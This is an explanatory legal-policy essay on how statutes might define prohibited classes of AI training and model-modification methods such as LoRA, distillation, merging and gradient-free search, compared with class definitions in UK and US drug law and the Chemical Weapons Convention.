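# Defining prohibited classes of AI training and model-modification methods

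## How AI models are trained and altered, and the limits of naming methods

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a file of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A legislature that wants to forbid certain ways of making or altering models can name the methods, or it can write a class definition, which covers every method or model with stated features, whether or not it is named. Drug and chemical weapons schedules already cover families of substances this way. Naming is simpler, but it works badly in this field because developers have many ways to produce the same behaviour and keep finding new ones.

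### The methods

Training normally starts with pre-training. Developers run an untrained model over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and gradually adjust its weights to make it better at predicting such material. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

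Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples from a particular field, such as a large collection of radiology images. They then calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and adjust the weights in that direction. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

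Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model produces its own answers, a human rater or an automatic check grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. The developer freezes the original weights, trains only the added ones and can save those as a separate file. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is now the dominant version.

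Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to save money. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's legal study of the EU's AI Act, describes a smaller model that learns to mimic a larger one and costs less to run. The new model need not contain any of the original model's weights, and its developer need never have seen them.

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one set without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the techniques, the simplest of which averages the weights number by number. This works best on models that share a base model, because fine-tuning has changed each of them only slightly from the same starting weights, and the averaged model still performs well. Plain averaging of two models with separate origins typically produces a broken model. Free software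 such as MergeKit lets people merge models without deep knowledge of the algorithms.

Gradient-free search changes a model's weights by trial and selection, without calculating gradients. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes 30 versions of the model, each with different random noise added to all its weights, and scores their answers. It then shifts the original weights by the average of the 30 noise patterns, each weighted by its score, and repeats the cycle.

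Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A developer can write standing instructions into the prompt, have the model base its answers on a chosen set of documents, or add a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal signals while it runs. Hacker and Holweg's scale of customisation runs from prompting at the bottom to distillation at the top. The scale is a fair guide to how deep the technical intervention goes, but it predicts behavioural change poorly, since a few lines of instructions can make a polite assistant behave quite differently.

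### How small an altered model can be

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take one with 4096 rows and 4096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 numbers, about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves this table, W₀, as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin tables:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns, then BA is a full 4096 by 4096 table, although the developer has trained only the entries of B and A. The shared dimension, here 8, is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same example values and gives the adapter's size as the rank times the matrix's total number of inputs and outputs. The adapter therefore has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original.

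The saving can be even larger for a whole model. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at rank 4 and in only some of its matrices. This cut the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculate that the original and a hundred altered versions together take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Reinforcement learning supplies so little information that a small adapter can hold it. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt (right or wrong), yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed equally well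 on small and medium datasets, but LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines tested only reasoning and instruction following, so the result extends to other kinds of behaviour only by inference, but most post-training falls within the range where the company found no difference.

An altered model can therefore circulate as a small file, though the recipient also needs the original. If the original is openly published, the recipient can download it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that the number of ready-made adapters is growing and cites Civitai and Hugging Face, two public sites for sharing models.

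The recipient can also permanently merge the addition by computing W₀ + BA, which produces a single file of the same size and layout as a fully fine-tuned model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods still leave weight matrices with very different mathematical structure. An examiner who has the original weights could subtract them from the merged ones and check the rank of the result. This might help prove how someone made a model, but it would matter much less to a person talking to it.

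### Why a list of named methods ages

A statute that bans LoRA by name has to define it. The natural definition, from Hu and colleagues, is that the original weights stay frozen while the developer trains two small matrices whose product starts at zero. Published variants differ from LoRA in ways that a defence lawyer could use to argue that the ban does not cover them. PiSSA builds its two small matrices from the largest components of the original weights, so their product does not start at zero. It then freezes what is left after subtracting that product, so the frozen weights are not the original ones. DoRA learns magnitude and direction separately. VeRA trains 4,104 numbers for the matrix above, where LoRA trains 65,536 at the same rank.

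If a ban lists methods by name, a developer can swap a listed method for an unlisted one and lose almost no performance, because LoRA's variants perform about as well as plain LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA and DoRA, on four kinds of task and on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Several of the variants had come with claims of large improvements. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each method, and all ten then peaked within 1–2% of one another. On one small model doing mathematics, the best and worst differed by 0.84%. Many of the earlier gains may have come from comparing methods at a single setting that happened to suit one of them, since 46 of the 64 earlier papers the team checked had used a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*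 (2026) reports a similar result, with several variants ahead at small learning rates and the lead fading as plain LoRA approaches its best.

The meaning of a method's name can also change over time. In 2021, Hu and colleagues used "adapter" for extra layers inserted into a network and presented LoRA as an alternative. In 2025, Thinking Machines called LoRA's two matrices an adapter, while Hacker and Holweg, at about the same time, still listed adapter tuning and LoRA as separate techniques. A court interpreting "adapter" in a 2021 statute would have to choose a meaning, and the technical literature of that year would support the one that excludes LoRA.

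A list of prohibited methods can also miss those that nobody thought practical when it was written. Earlier work had mostly tried gradient-free search on networks with no more than a few million weights, sometimes using 10,000 or more noisy copies of the network per round, and researchers generally thought it impractical for models with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues made it work at that scale with 30 copies. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target. The search raised the accuracy of one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run on the same model reached 32.5%. One puzzle is thin evidence that the method is better in general, and the comparison comes from the people who developed it, but a substitute only has to be good enough to get around a ban. *Fine-Tuning Language Models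 to Know What They Know* (2026) has since used the same family of methods to train models to judge their own knowledge. A drafter in 2024 who defined training as adjustment by gradients would have covered nearly all serious training of large models, but by autumn 2025 that definition would have excluded a workable method.

Merging is a harder problem for the list than any of these, because a developer who averages two downloaded files has not trained anything.

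### Precise rules and open standards

A law that simply bans LoRA is under-inclusive, because it misses other methods it was meant to reach, such as PiSSA and merging. It is also over-inclusive, because it covers conduct it was not meant to reach, such as using LoRA to adapt a model to summarise insurance claims. A law could instead use looser wording, forbidding anyone to alter a model in an unreasonably dangerous way and leaving the courts to work out what that means.

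*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice in terms of cost. Lawmakers set the content of a rule when they enact it, whereas a court or agency determines the content of a standard when applying it to past conduct. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out at low cost how it applies to what they plan to do.

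Model training methods keep changing, so the expense of writing a good rule recurs every year or two, which favours a standard. But people who make and share adapters often work alone and without legal advice, and a standard whose meaning becomes clear only at trial gives them little guidance. The problem is worse if the penalty is criminal.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from the question of when it fixes those distinctions. Much of what people dislike about rules is their crudeness. A legislature can fix a rule's content in advance and still draw the line more carefully than a list of names allows. Class definitions try to do this by defining forbidden methods in advance by their features, so that a method with a new name, or no name yet, is covered if it has those features.

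### What a class definition can turn on

The most direct choice is a structural definition, which identifies a method by what someone does to the model. For example, it could cover any process that changes the model's weights. A law can also define methods by the source of the training data, including whose outputs the model learns from, which is the natural way to cover distillation.

Functional definitions are based on either purpose, meaning what the developer is training the model to do, or effect, meaning what the finished model can do. The two can differ a good deal for the same model.

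A law can also set the boundary with a number. The familiar example is a compute threshold, a legal limit stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the arithmetic steps used in training. A law could also count the share of a model's weights that have been altered. Finally, a law could extend an existing ban to whatever derives from, or closely resembles, something the ban already covers. Resemblance is hard to measure, however. Song and Zheng explain that one can reorder the units inside a network's layers, and rearrange the connections to match, without changing any output. Two models that behave identically can therefore look very different when their weights are compared number by number.

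### Eight test cases

All of these forms can be tried on the same eight cases. The cases share one target, taken from a Tennessee bill, which is a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The table's last column applies the simplest kind of law, a ban on using full fine-tuning or LoRA to train a model towards that behaviour.

| Case | What happens | Does the ban on named methods cover it? |
|---|---|---|
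| A | A developer fully fine-tunes a model towards the behaviour | Yes |
| B | A developer does the same with an adapter and shares the adapter | Yes, if the adapter fits the definition of LoRA |
| C | Somebody merges two existing models, and the result has the behaviour | No |
| D | Somebody gets the behaviour through prompts or steering, with the weights unchanged | No |
| E | A developer reaches the behaviour by gradient-free search over the weights | Open to dispute |
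| F | A developer trains a new model on the outputs of the model from case A | No |
| G | A developer fine-tunes for another purpose, and the behaviour appears as a side effect | Not if "towards" means purpose |
| H | A researcher does exactly what the developer in A does, in order to build a detector | Yes, by mistake |

The dispute over E is about what "full fine-tuning" means. Hu and colleagues describe it as repeatedly following the gradient, which excludes the search. Qiu and colleagues call their method fine-tuning of the full parameters, a usage that includes it. Both usages are respectable, but a defendant would cite Hu and colleagues to argue that the search isn't covered.

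Hacker and Holweg describe a version of Case G in which a company tunes an assistant on human feedback, but the training leaves out psychological warning signs. Without the company intending it, the assistant ends up giving harmful or suicidal advice in sensitive conversations. It is a policy choice whether the law should treat this as a breach of the same prohibition, as a matter for product liability, or not as a legal matter at all, but a definition has to make that choice clear.

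Case H poses the opposite problem. The researcher in H and the developer in A may use the same data and code and end up with the same weights, so a definition based only on what someone did to the model would treat them the same. They differ in their purpose and in what happens to the model afterwards, so a law meant to exempt the researcher must refer to one of these or provide for permits.

A drafter could remove the two method names from the ban, so that it forbids training a model towards the behaviour by any means. The ban would then cover cases E and F, but not C and D, because neither merging nor prompting trains anything. A broader ban on causing a model to behave this way would cover C and D, and also G, since it would no longer refer to purpose. It would also cover anyone who types a prompt meant to get such an answer from an ordinary chatbot, including a parent or a journalist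 checking whether the product is safe.

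## How drug and chemical weapons law defines families of substances

Drug legislators faced this problem long before AI developers did. According to the British law firm Mills & Reeve, the government added nearly 500 drugs to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, but makers kept altering the listed compounds just enough that the law no longer covered them. Legislatures have also defined whole families of substances by their chemical structure, their similarity to a banned drug, their effect, or the purpose for which someone holds them.

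### A core structure and its permitted changes

A chemist can draw a drug molecule as a core with smaller groups of atoms attached at particular positions. Swapping one of these groups gives a different compound, often with a similar effect. A structural definition names the core and lists the positions that may vary and the types of group allowed there. A definition that allows ten groups at each of three positions covers 1,000 compounds, including any that nobody has made yet.

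British law has used such "generic definitions" since 1977. UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, Schedule 2* contains one from 1986 for fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. It covers any compound "structurally derived from fentanyl by modification in any of the following ways" and lists six kinds of change. One is replacing the "N-propionyl group by another acyl group". The N-propionyl group is a short chain of atoms attached to a nitrogen. It belongs to a large chemical family called acyl groups, so this one line covers many compounds.

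The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, does the same in American law. It permanently puts "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the strictest category of US drug control. They had been under temporary control since February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change. The American and British definitions both start from fentanyl but have different boundaries. For one of fentanyl's rings, the American text covers compounds with a different ring in its place, while the British text covers only additions to the original ring.

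Nobody can publish a complete list of such a class. The HALT Act authorises the Attorney General to publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but the ban also covers substances that fit and are not listed. The British government's *Controlled drugs list* (2016) states that it is not exhaustive, and a later update added nitrous oxide, which had been missing. A seller therefore has to compare a compound's structure with the definition, or pay a chemist to do it. This is a burden, but there is usually a definite answer, and two competent chemists should agree on it.

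Structural definitions still miss some closely related compounds. The British definition of phenethylamines, the family that includes ecstasy, dates from 1977, and in 2002 the government added 35 more phenethylamine derivatives by name. It also extended its controls on nitazenes, a family of opioids, in stages. The 1971 Act named two nitazenes from the start, and the government added fourteen more by name on 20 March 2024 and a generic definition on 15 January 2025. The Home Office's *UK circular 002/2025* (2025) announced the generic definition together with controls on 22 substances.

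The nitazene definition is more careful than the 1986 definition for fentanyl. It limits several of the added chains to between three and six carbon atoms, and the whole molecule to a mass of 500 atomic mass units. The fentanyl definition has no such limits, so a word like "alkyl" covers a carbon chain of any length, and the definition includes compounds that would probably never work as drugs.

Drafters also have to exclude medicines that fit the definition. The British definition for cathinones, a family of stimulants, excludes bupropion, which doctors prescribe for depression and to help people stop smoking. Another clause excludes dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant. The HALT Act excludes anything that Congress or the Attorney General has listed individually elsewhere, which keeps the surgical anaesthetic sufentanil out of the class. These exclusions protect only the compounds that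 someone thought to list. In December 2016 the UK widened its definition of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, and the new wording also covered compounds that pharmaceutical researchers were using for unrelated work. The government narrowed the definition in 2019.

Mistakes like this happen because a molecule's structure is an imperfect guide to its effect. Naloxone, which paramedics use to reverse opioid overdoses, differs from the opioid oxymorphone only in the group attached to one nitrogen atom.

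### Similarity to a banned drug

Congress took a shorter approach in the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which doesn't describe any family in advance. Courts must treat an "analogue" as a Schedule I drug if somebody intends it for human consumption. The definition in the U.S. Code has three clauses. The first requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. The second requires a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug. The third is met if the person in question claims that the substance has such an effect or intends it to.

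An "or" joins the clauses, so on a plain reading any one of them would be enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that this reading would make concentrated alcohol or caffeine an analogue because of its effect, and powdered sugar an analogue if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. He therefore required that a substance have a similar structure and also meet one of the two clauses about effect. An earlier House bill had put "and" after the clause on structure, but Congress dropped the "and" without explanation.

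Courts have disagreed about that missing word ever since. A federal appeals decision on FindLaw lists courts that require both structure and effect, one that stated the test with "or", and one that expressly declined to choose. In 2015 the Supreme Court assumed that prosecutors must prove both, but did not decide the question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017* would have created a new schedule for substances with a similar structure and an "actual or predicted" effect. The word "predicted" would have let the government act without waiting for evidence in people, but the bill never became law.

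The requirement of human consumption protects industrial and laboratory chemicals, but it also let dealers try to evade the law by labeling drugs "not for human consumption". Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, as Congress amended it in 2018, such a label is not enough by itself to prove that a substance was not intended for human consumption. A court may also consider how the product was marketed, whether it works for its advertised purpose, and how its price compares with the usual price of the product it is advertised as.

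### Fair notice and knowledge

"Substantially similar" is an open standard of the kind Kaplow describes, and the US Constitution limits the use of such standards in criminal law. American courts will strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. A statute can be too vague in general or only as applied to particular facts.

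The defendants in *Forbes* had allegedly sold alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which Upjohn had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn after finding toxic side effects. No schedule listed it, and anyone could buy it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors called it an analogue of two hallucinogens, DMT and DET. Two pharmacologists testified for the defence that the structures were not substantially similar. A chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) said they were, because all three compounds belong to the tryptamine family. A second DEA chemist disagreed, because AET has a different type of nitrogen group. The first chemist also conceded that reputable scientists disagree even on how to judge similarity. Forbes knew that a federal prosecutor had already declined to bring a case against him over AET for this reason.

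The Colorado court dismissed the charges, ruling that the definition was void as applied to AET because nobody could find out beforehand whether it covered the substance, and any trial would have been a dispute between experts. The government then returned to the older method of listing the substance by name. *AET Legal Status*, a page on the drug information site Erowid, dates AET's emergency scheduling to 12 March 1993.

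*Forbes* has had limited influence. A later appeals decision on Justia rejected a vagueness challenge that relied on it. A 2002 district court opinion on CounselStack upheld the Act as applied to two other tryptamines, one of which, AMT, differs from AET by a single carbon atom and its hydrogens. That ruling is easier to reconcile with *Forbes* than the chemistry suggests, because *Forbes* relied heavily on the disagreement among the government's own chemists and the earlier refusal to prosecute. In NACDL's *Memorandum of Amicus Curiae National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* and the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024), defence lawyers still argue that the Act is too vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid.

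Judge Babcock also objected that the definition did not require the defendant to know about the similarity. The U.S. Supreme Court largely removed that objection in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video store with "bath salts", which he compared to cocaine and crystal meth and often labelled as unfit for human consumption or free of controlled analogues. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effects and intended people to consume it.

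The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can prove that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was. Or they can prove that he knew what the substance was and which features make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. Concealment and evasive behaviour can count as circumstantial evidence of this knowledge. The Court added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness, since it narrows the prohibition and limits prosecutors' discretion.

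Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always suffice. He suspected that most readers could not say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, was a controlled substance (it was hydrocodone). Proof by features works well for a dealer who has read a lab report, but when chemists themselves disagree about whether two structures are similar, it is hard to see what it would mean for a dealer to know that they are.

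### Effect on the user

The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines substances by their effect rather than their chemistry. It covers anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the Act exempts it. The substance must affect the person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Altering a drug's molecule therefore doesn't take it outside the definition if it still has this effect.

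Alcohol, tobacco and coffee all meet this definition, so the Act depends on a schedule of exemptions, which ministers can extend with Parliament's approval. The UK Police Law Blog describes a very wide definition with a similarly wide list of exceptions. BarristerBlogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) says the Act probably covers flowers, incense and air freshener too. The author calls this point slightly frivolous because nobody will prosecute a florist, but a law that works sensibly only if prosecutors ignore part of it gives them the discretion that worried the court in *Forbes*.

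The offences' knowledge requirements provide some of this narrowing. A supplier commits an offence only if he knows or suspects, or ought to know or suspect, that the substance is psychoactive, and knows that somebody is likely to consume it for that effect or is reckless about whether they will. This excludes a florist, whose customers do not consume flowers for a psychoactive effect. The test for a producer is stricter, since he must actually know or suspect that the substance is psychoactive. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

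Products nearer the boundary led to real disputes. Before the Act took effect, the government's scientific advisers concluded that alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", fell outside it because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed when the defence argued that the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument for gas sold for recreation. A substance's effect can be as open to dispute as its structure, and it takes longer to establish.

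### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and this exception applies only as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

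Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and water companies use it by the tonne, but it becomes a chemical weapon once somebody loads it into a bomb to poison people. The same purpose-based criterion covers a nerve agent that nobody has yet invented. Because the types and quantities of a chemical must fit its stated purpose, inspectors don't have to take that purpose on trust. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify grams of nerve agent but not a warehouse full. The Convention also limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total.

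The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, partly by listing structural families like those in drug law. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which the schedules did not list. Member states added Novichok families and some other nerve agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The Salisbury agent was already a chemical weapon under the convention before the change, and the new entries added the duty to declare such agents and accept inspections.

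A purpose test is only as clear as its list of permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a fentanyl-type aerosol, and more than 120 hostages died. Whether this counted as law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, remained in dispute until 2021, when the member states voted that using such aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

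### What happened after the bans

Supporters of class definitions expect them to stop substitution. Senator John Cornyn's office (2025) defended the HALT Act by arguing that traffickers produce variants of fentanyl to evade the law. The evidence that class bans stop this is mixed, and nearly all of it compares figures from before and after a ban, which cannot by itself show what the ban caused.

The temporary US class ban on fentanyl-related substances, which began in February 2018, may well have suppressed fentanyl variants, but other factors may have contributed to their decline. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances that no schedule named individually fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. The DEA was also listing individual variants by name in this period, which may have taken some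 of them out of the count, and China, a major source, imposed its own class ban in May 2019. Traffickers may also have had less need for variants because Mexican groups were making so much ordinary fentanyl. The class ban could do little about ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, and US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022.

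Synthetic cannabinoids provide better evidence of substitution, because new compounds repeatedly appeared just outside the legal definitions. ACMD, the expert council that advises the British government on drugs, proposed a generic definition in 2009, and a second set of controls followed its 2012 report. It later reported that shops and websites were selling a "third generation" of these compounds that fell outside both sets of controls, and it proposed another definition. These products have little purpose except to imitate cannabis, so this pattern is probably not a coincidence. Even so, nobody knows how many people would have used the earlier compounds without the class ban.

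No fentanyl definition covers nitazenes, because they have a different chemical core. Chemists developed them in the 1950s, and they began to appear widely in the drug supply around 2019, soon after the United States and China banned fentanyl variants. The bans may have pushed suppliers from one family to the other, but the evidence for this is weaker than the timing suggests. Britain has banned fentanyl variants as a class since 1986, more than thirty years before nitazenes became a problem there. Suppliers serve a world market, so foreign bans could still have contributed, but so could the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium growing, which threatened Europe's heroin supply. The Office for National Statistics counted 195 registered deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales in 2024, up from 52 the year before.

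The Home Office's 2018 review of the Psychoactive Substances Act also compared figures from before and after, with no control group. It found that open sale in shops had largely ended. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a household survey, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17. But street dealers had taken over part of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people, whom the survey does not reach. The effect on shops is the most believable finding, since they had traded openly because it was legal and stopped once the Act banned it. The fall in use is harder to attribute to the Act, partly because the wider cannabinoid definition came into force in the same survey year.

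### What carries over to AI

All four models can be adapted to AI, but the structural one would lose the most effectiveness. Chemists everywhere describe a compound's structure in the same exact notation, and a laboratory can determine that structure from a seized sample. Training methods have no agreed notation, and even their names shift in meaning, as "adapter" did. A finished AI model may also carry little trace of how it was made.

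Chemical structure is an imperfect guide to what a drug does, but a training method is a far worse guide to what a model does. A LoRA run on insurance claims and one on messages that encourage self-harm can have identical code, settings and adapter size. The runs differ in their data, and the result also depends on the model the developer started with. Training methods therefore have no dangerous core that a definition could name. A structural class could still be useful for AI if the definition added a second condition about purpose or effect, which is how most courts have read the Analogue Act.

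*Forbes* shows the risk of defining a class by similarity. Two chemists from the same agency disagreed about the same drawings, even though the drawings used an exact notation. A court comparing two training methods or two models would have no such notation.

The general purpose criterion is the closest match to case H, the researcher building a detector. A defensive chemist and a weapon maker may hold the same substance. But the Convention uses quantity to check a person's stated purpose, and quantity means little for a file that anyone can copy for free. A drafter would need another outward sign of purpose, such as who has access to the weights and whether the researcher has published them.

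The knowledge requirement transfers more easily. Under a rule like the one in *McFadden*, prosecutors could convict a developer who knew what behaviour he was training into a model, even if he had never read the statute. The developer in case G, who produced the behaviour by accident, would escape conviction, at least until he found out about it. Someone who merges two downloaded models, as in case C, might not know what the result will do.

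Developers would probably replace banned training methods faster than chemists replaced banned drugs, although this is an inference from the effort and risk involved, and nobody has measured it. A chemist has to devise another synthesis, find ingredients and risk poisoning customers, while a developer can often switch from LoRA to one of its variants by changing a line in a settings file.

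## Definitions by what is done to the model

A structural definition has to describe AI training methods without relying on their names. Five fields cover most of what matters: what the developer changes, what signal drives the change, where the data comes from, how the search for better values works, and the scale of the training.

A company that uses LoRA to adapt a chatbot to insurance claims changes a small set of added weights. The signal is the model's error on example summaries, the data comes from the company's own files, and the search follows the gradient. The scale might be ten thousand examples and an afternoon on a rented chip. The gradient-free search that Qiu and colleagues ran differs in nearly every field. It changed all the original weights, used scores for the model's own answers as its signal, and searched with random noise. For a plain average of two downloaded models,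 the signal and data fields are blank because averaging uses neither.

A structural definition fixes some of these fields and leaves the others open. Each fixed field makes the class smaller and easier to recognise, but also adds a way for a near-variant to fall outside it. A near-variant is a method that differs slightly from the banned one and achieves much the same result. For example, PiSSA can fall outside a ban on LoRA because the ban fixes the first field very tightly, down to which numbers stay frozen.

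### Widening one definition step by step

Suppose a legislature forbids "updating a model's weights by gradient descent on prohibited examples", and defines prohibited examples as texts that encourage self-harm. The rule covers the developer in case A and the researcher in case H if they fine-tune on such texts. It also covers case F, where a new model is trained on the outputs of A's model, if those outputs encourage self-harm. Case B is arguable, because an adapter adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The rule does not cover the other four cases.

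Even this narrow text covers training that nobody meant to ban. A company that builds a filter for self-harm messages trains it on examples of them, normally by gradient descent. A drafter can exempt the filter by limiting the ban to updates that make a model more likely to produce such texts. The lack of a scale limit is a worse problem. One prohibited example is enough for a breach, and the web text that developers use for pre-training almost certainly contains some, so the ban, read literally, covers the pre-training of almost any large language model.

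The table starts from the original wording each time and relaxes one field.

| Field | New wording | Cases that enter | Lawful work that enters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | "weights, including any added to the model" | B | Filters for self-harm messages built as adapters |
| Signal | "examples, or scores that favour such texts" | A when the developer uses reinforcement learning; G if user ratings happen to favour such texts | Training one model to provoke another into harmful answers, in order to test it |
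| Data | "any examples" | G, and the rest of F | Nearly all fine-tuning |
| Search | "by any method" | E, if the search scores each version against the examples | Very little |
| Scale | Already open | None | None beyond the pre-training already covered |

Leaving the search method unspecified seems to do little harm, but only because the definition still specifies the data. Few people have an innocent reason to push a model towards texts that encourage self-harm, whatever method they use. If the law dropped the examples and regulated all gradient-free search, it would also cover legitimate work such as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used a reward that depended on the relationship between two separate outputs: the model's answer to a question and its statement about whether it knew the answer. Gradient-free search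 suits this goal because it can score a whole pattern of behaviour at once, while ordinary gradient descent works on individual examples and does not fit the goal easily.

Near-variants also tend to differ from the banned method in more than one field. Qiu and colleagues' search uses scores instead of examples, so a drafter must open both the search field and the signal field to cover the most likely version of case E. Prompting, in case D, changes no weights and usually involves no automatic search, so covering a hand-written prompt requires at least two changes to the definition.

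To cover merging, as in case C, the drafter has to drop the signal, the data and the search from the definition and forbid any operation that produces new weights with the behaviour. That is a definition by effect. If the drafter leaves out the behaviour to keep the definition structural, the ban covers every merge, as well as rounding a model's weights to save memory and the safety training that a company uses to remove the behaviour.

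Only the phrase "prohibited examples" in the original text relates to self-harm. The words about weights and gradients describe almost all modern AI development. A structural definition can therefore be broad about what the developer changes and how the search works, but it must specify something in the signal or the data that ties the method to the harm.

### Different operations with similar results

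Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the methods in cases E and C work well, so the gaps around those cases matter.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), one round of gradient-free search changes the weights like this:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + \dots + z_N e_N)$$

Here W is the full set of weights, and each e is the random noise in one of the N copies. Each z is that copy's score, in standard deviations above or below the average for the round, and α sets the size of the step. The update moves the weights towards the noise of copies that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below it.

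The experiment compared this search with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times, each answer is scored against the others, and the weights are updated by following the gradient. Both methods start from relative scores and differ mainly in how they turn those scores into new weights. They matched in accuracy but changed the weights in different ways. Qiu and colleagues had found that their own search did much better on one puzzle, so treating the two methods as equally accurate is the more cautious reading.

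The difference in geometry might help an investigator who has the weights from before and after training, because it suggests that the search leaves a trace. The investigator would still need a reliable test for that trace, which would be unnecessary under a law that does not specify the search method.

Merging is already common, and people can do it on consumer hardware. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, are merged. That figure covers only models entered in the ranking, so it may not hold for models in general, but a law that restricted merging as such would affect a lot of ordinary hobby and research work.

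A merge can leave the original model's abilities largely intact. *PGSB* (2026) describes a way of combining LoRA adapters and tests it on eight image tasks. Without further training, the merged model kept on average 98.38% of the original model's accuracy on seven other image datasets, which had not been used to train or merge the adapters. This result does not show that a merge can produce a chosen new behaviour, and it may not carry over from image recognition to chatbots.

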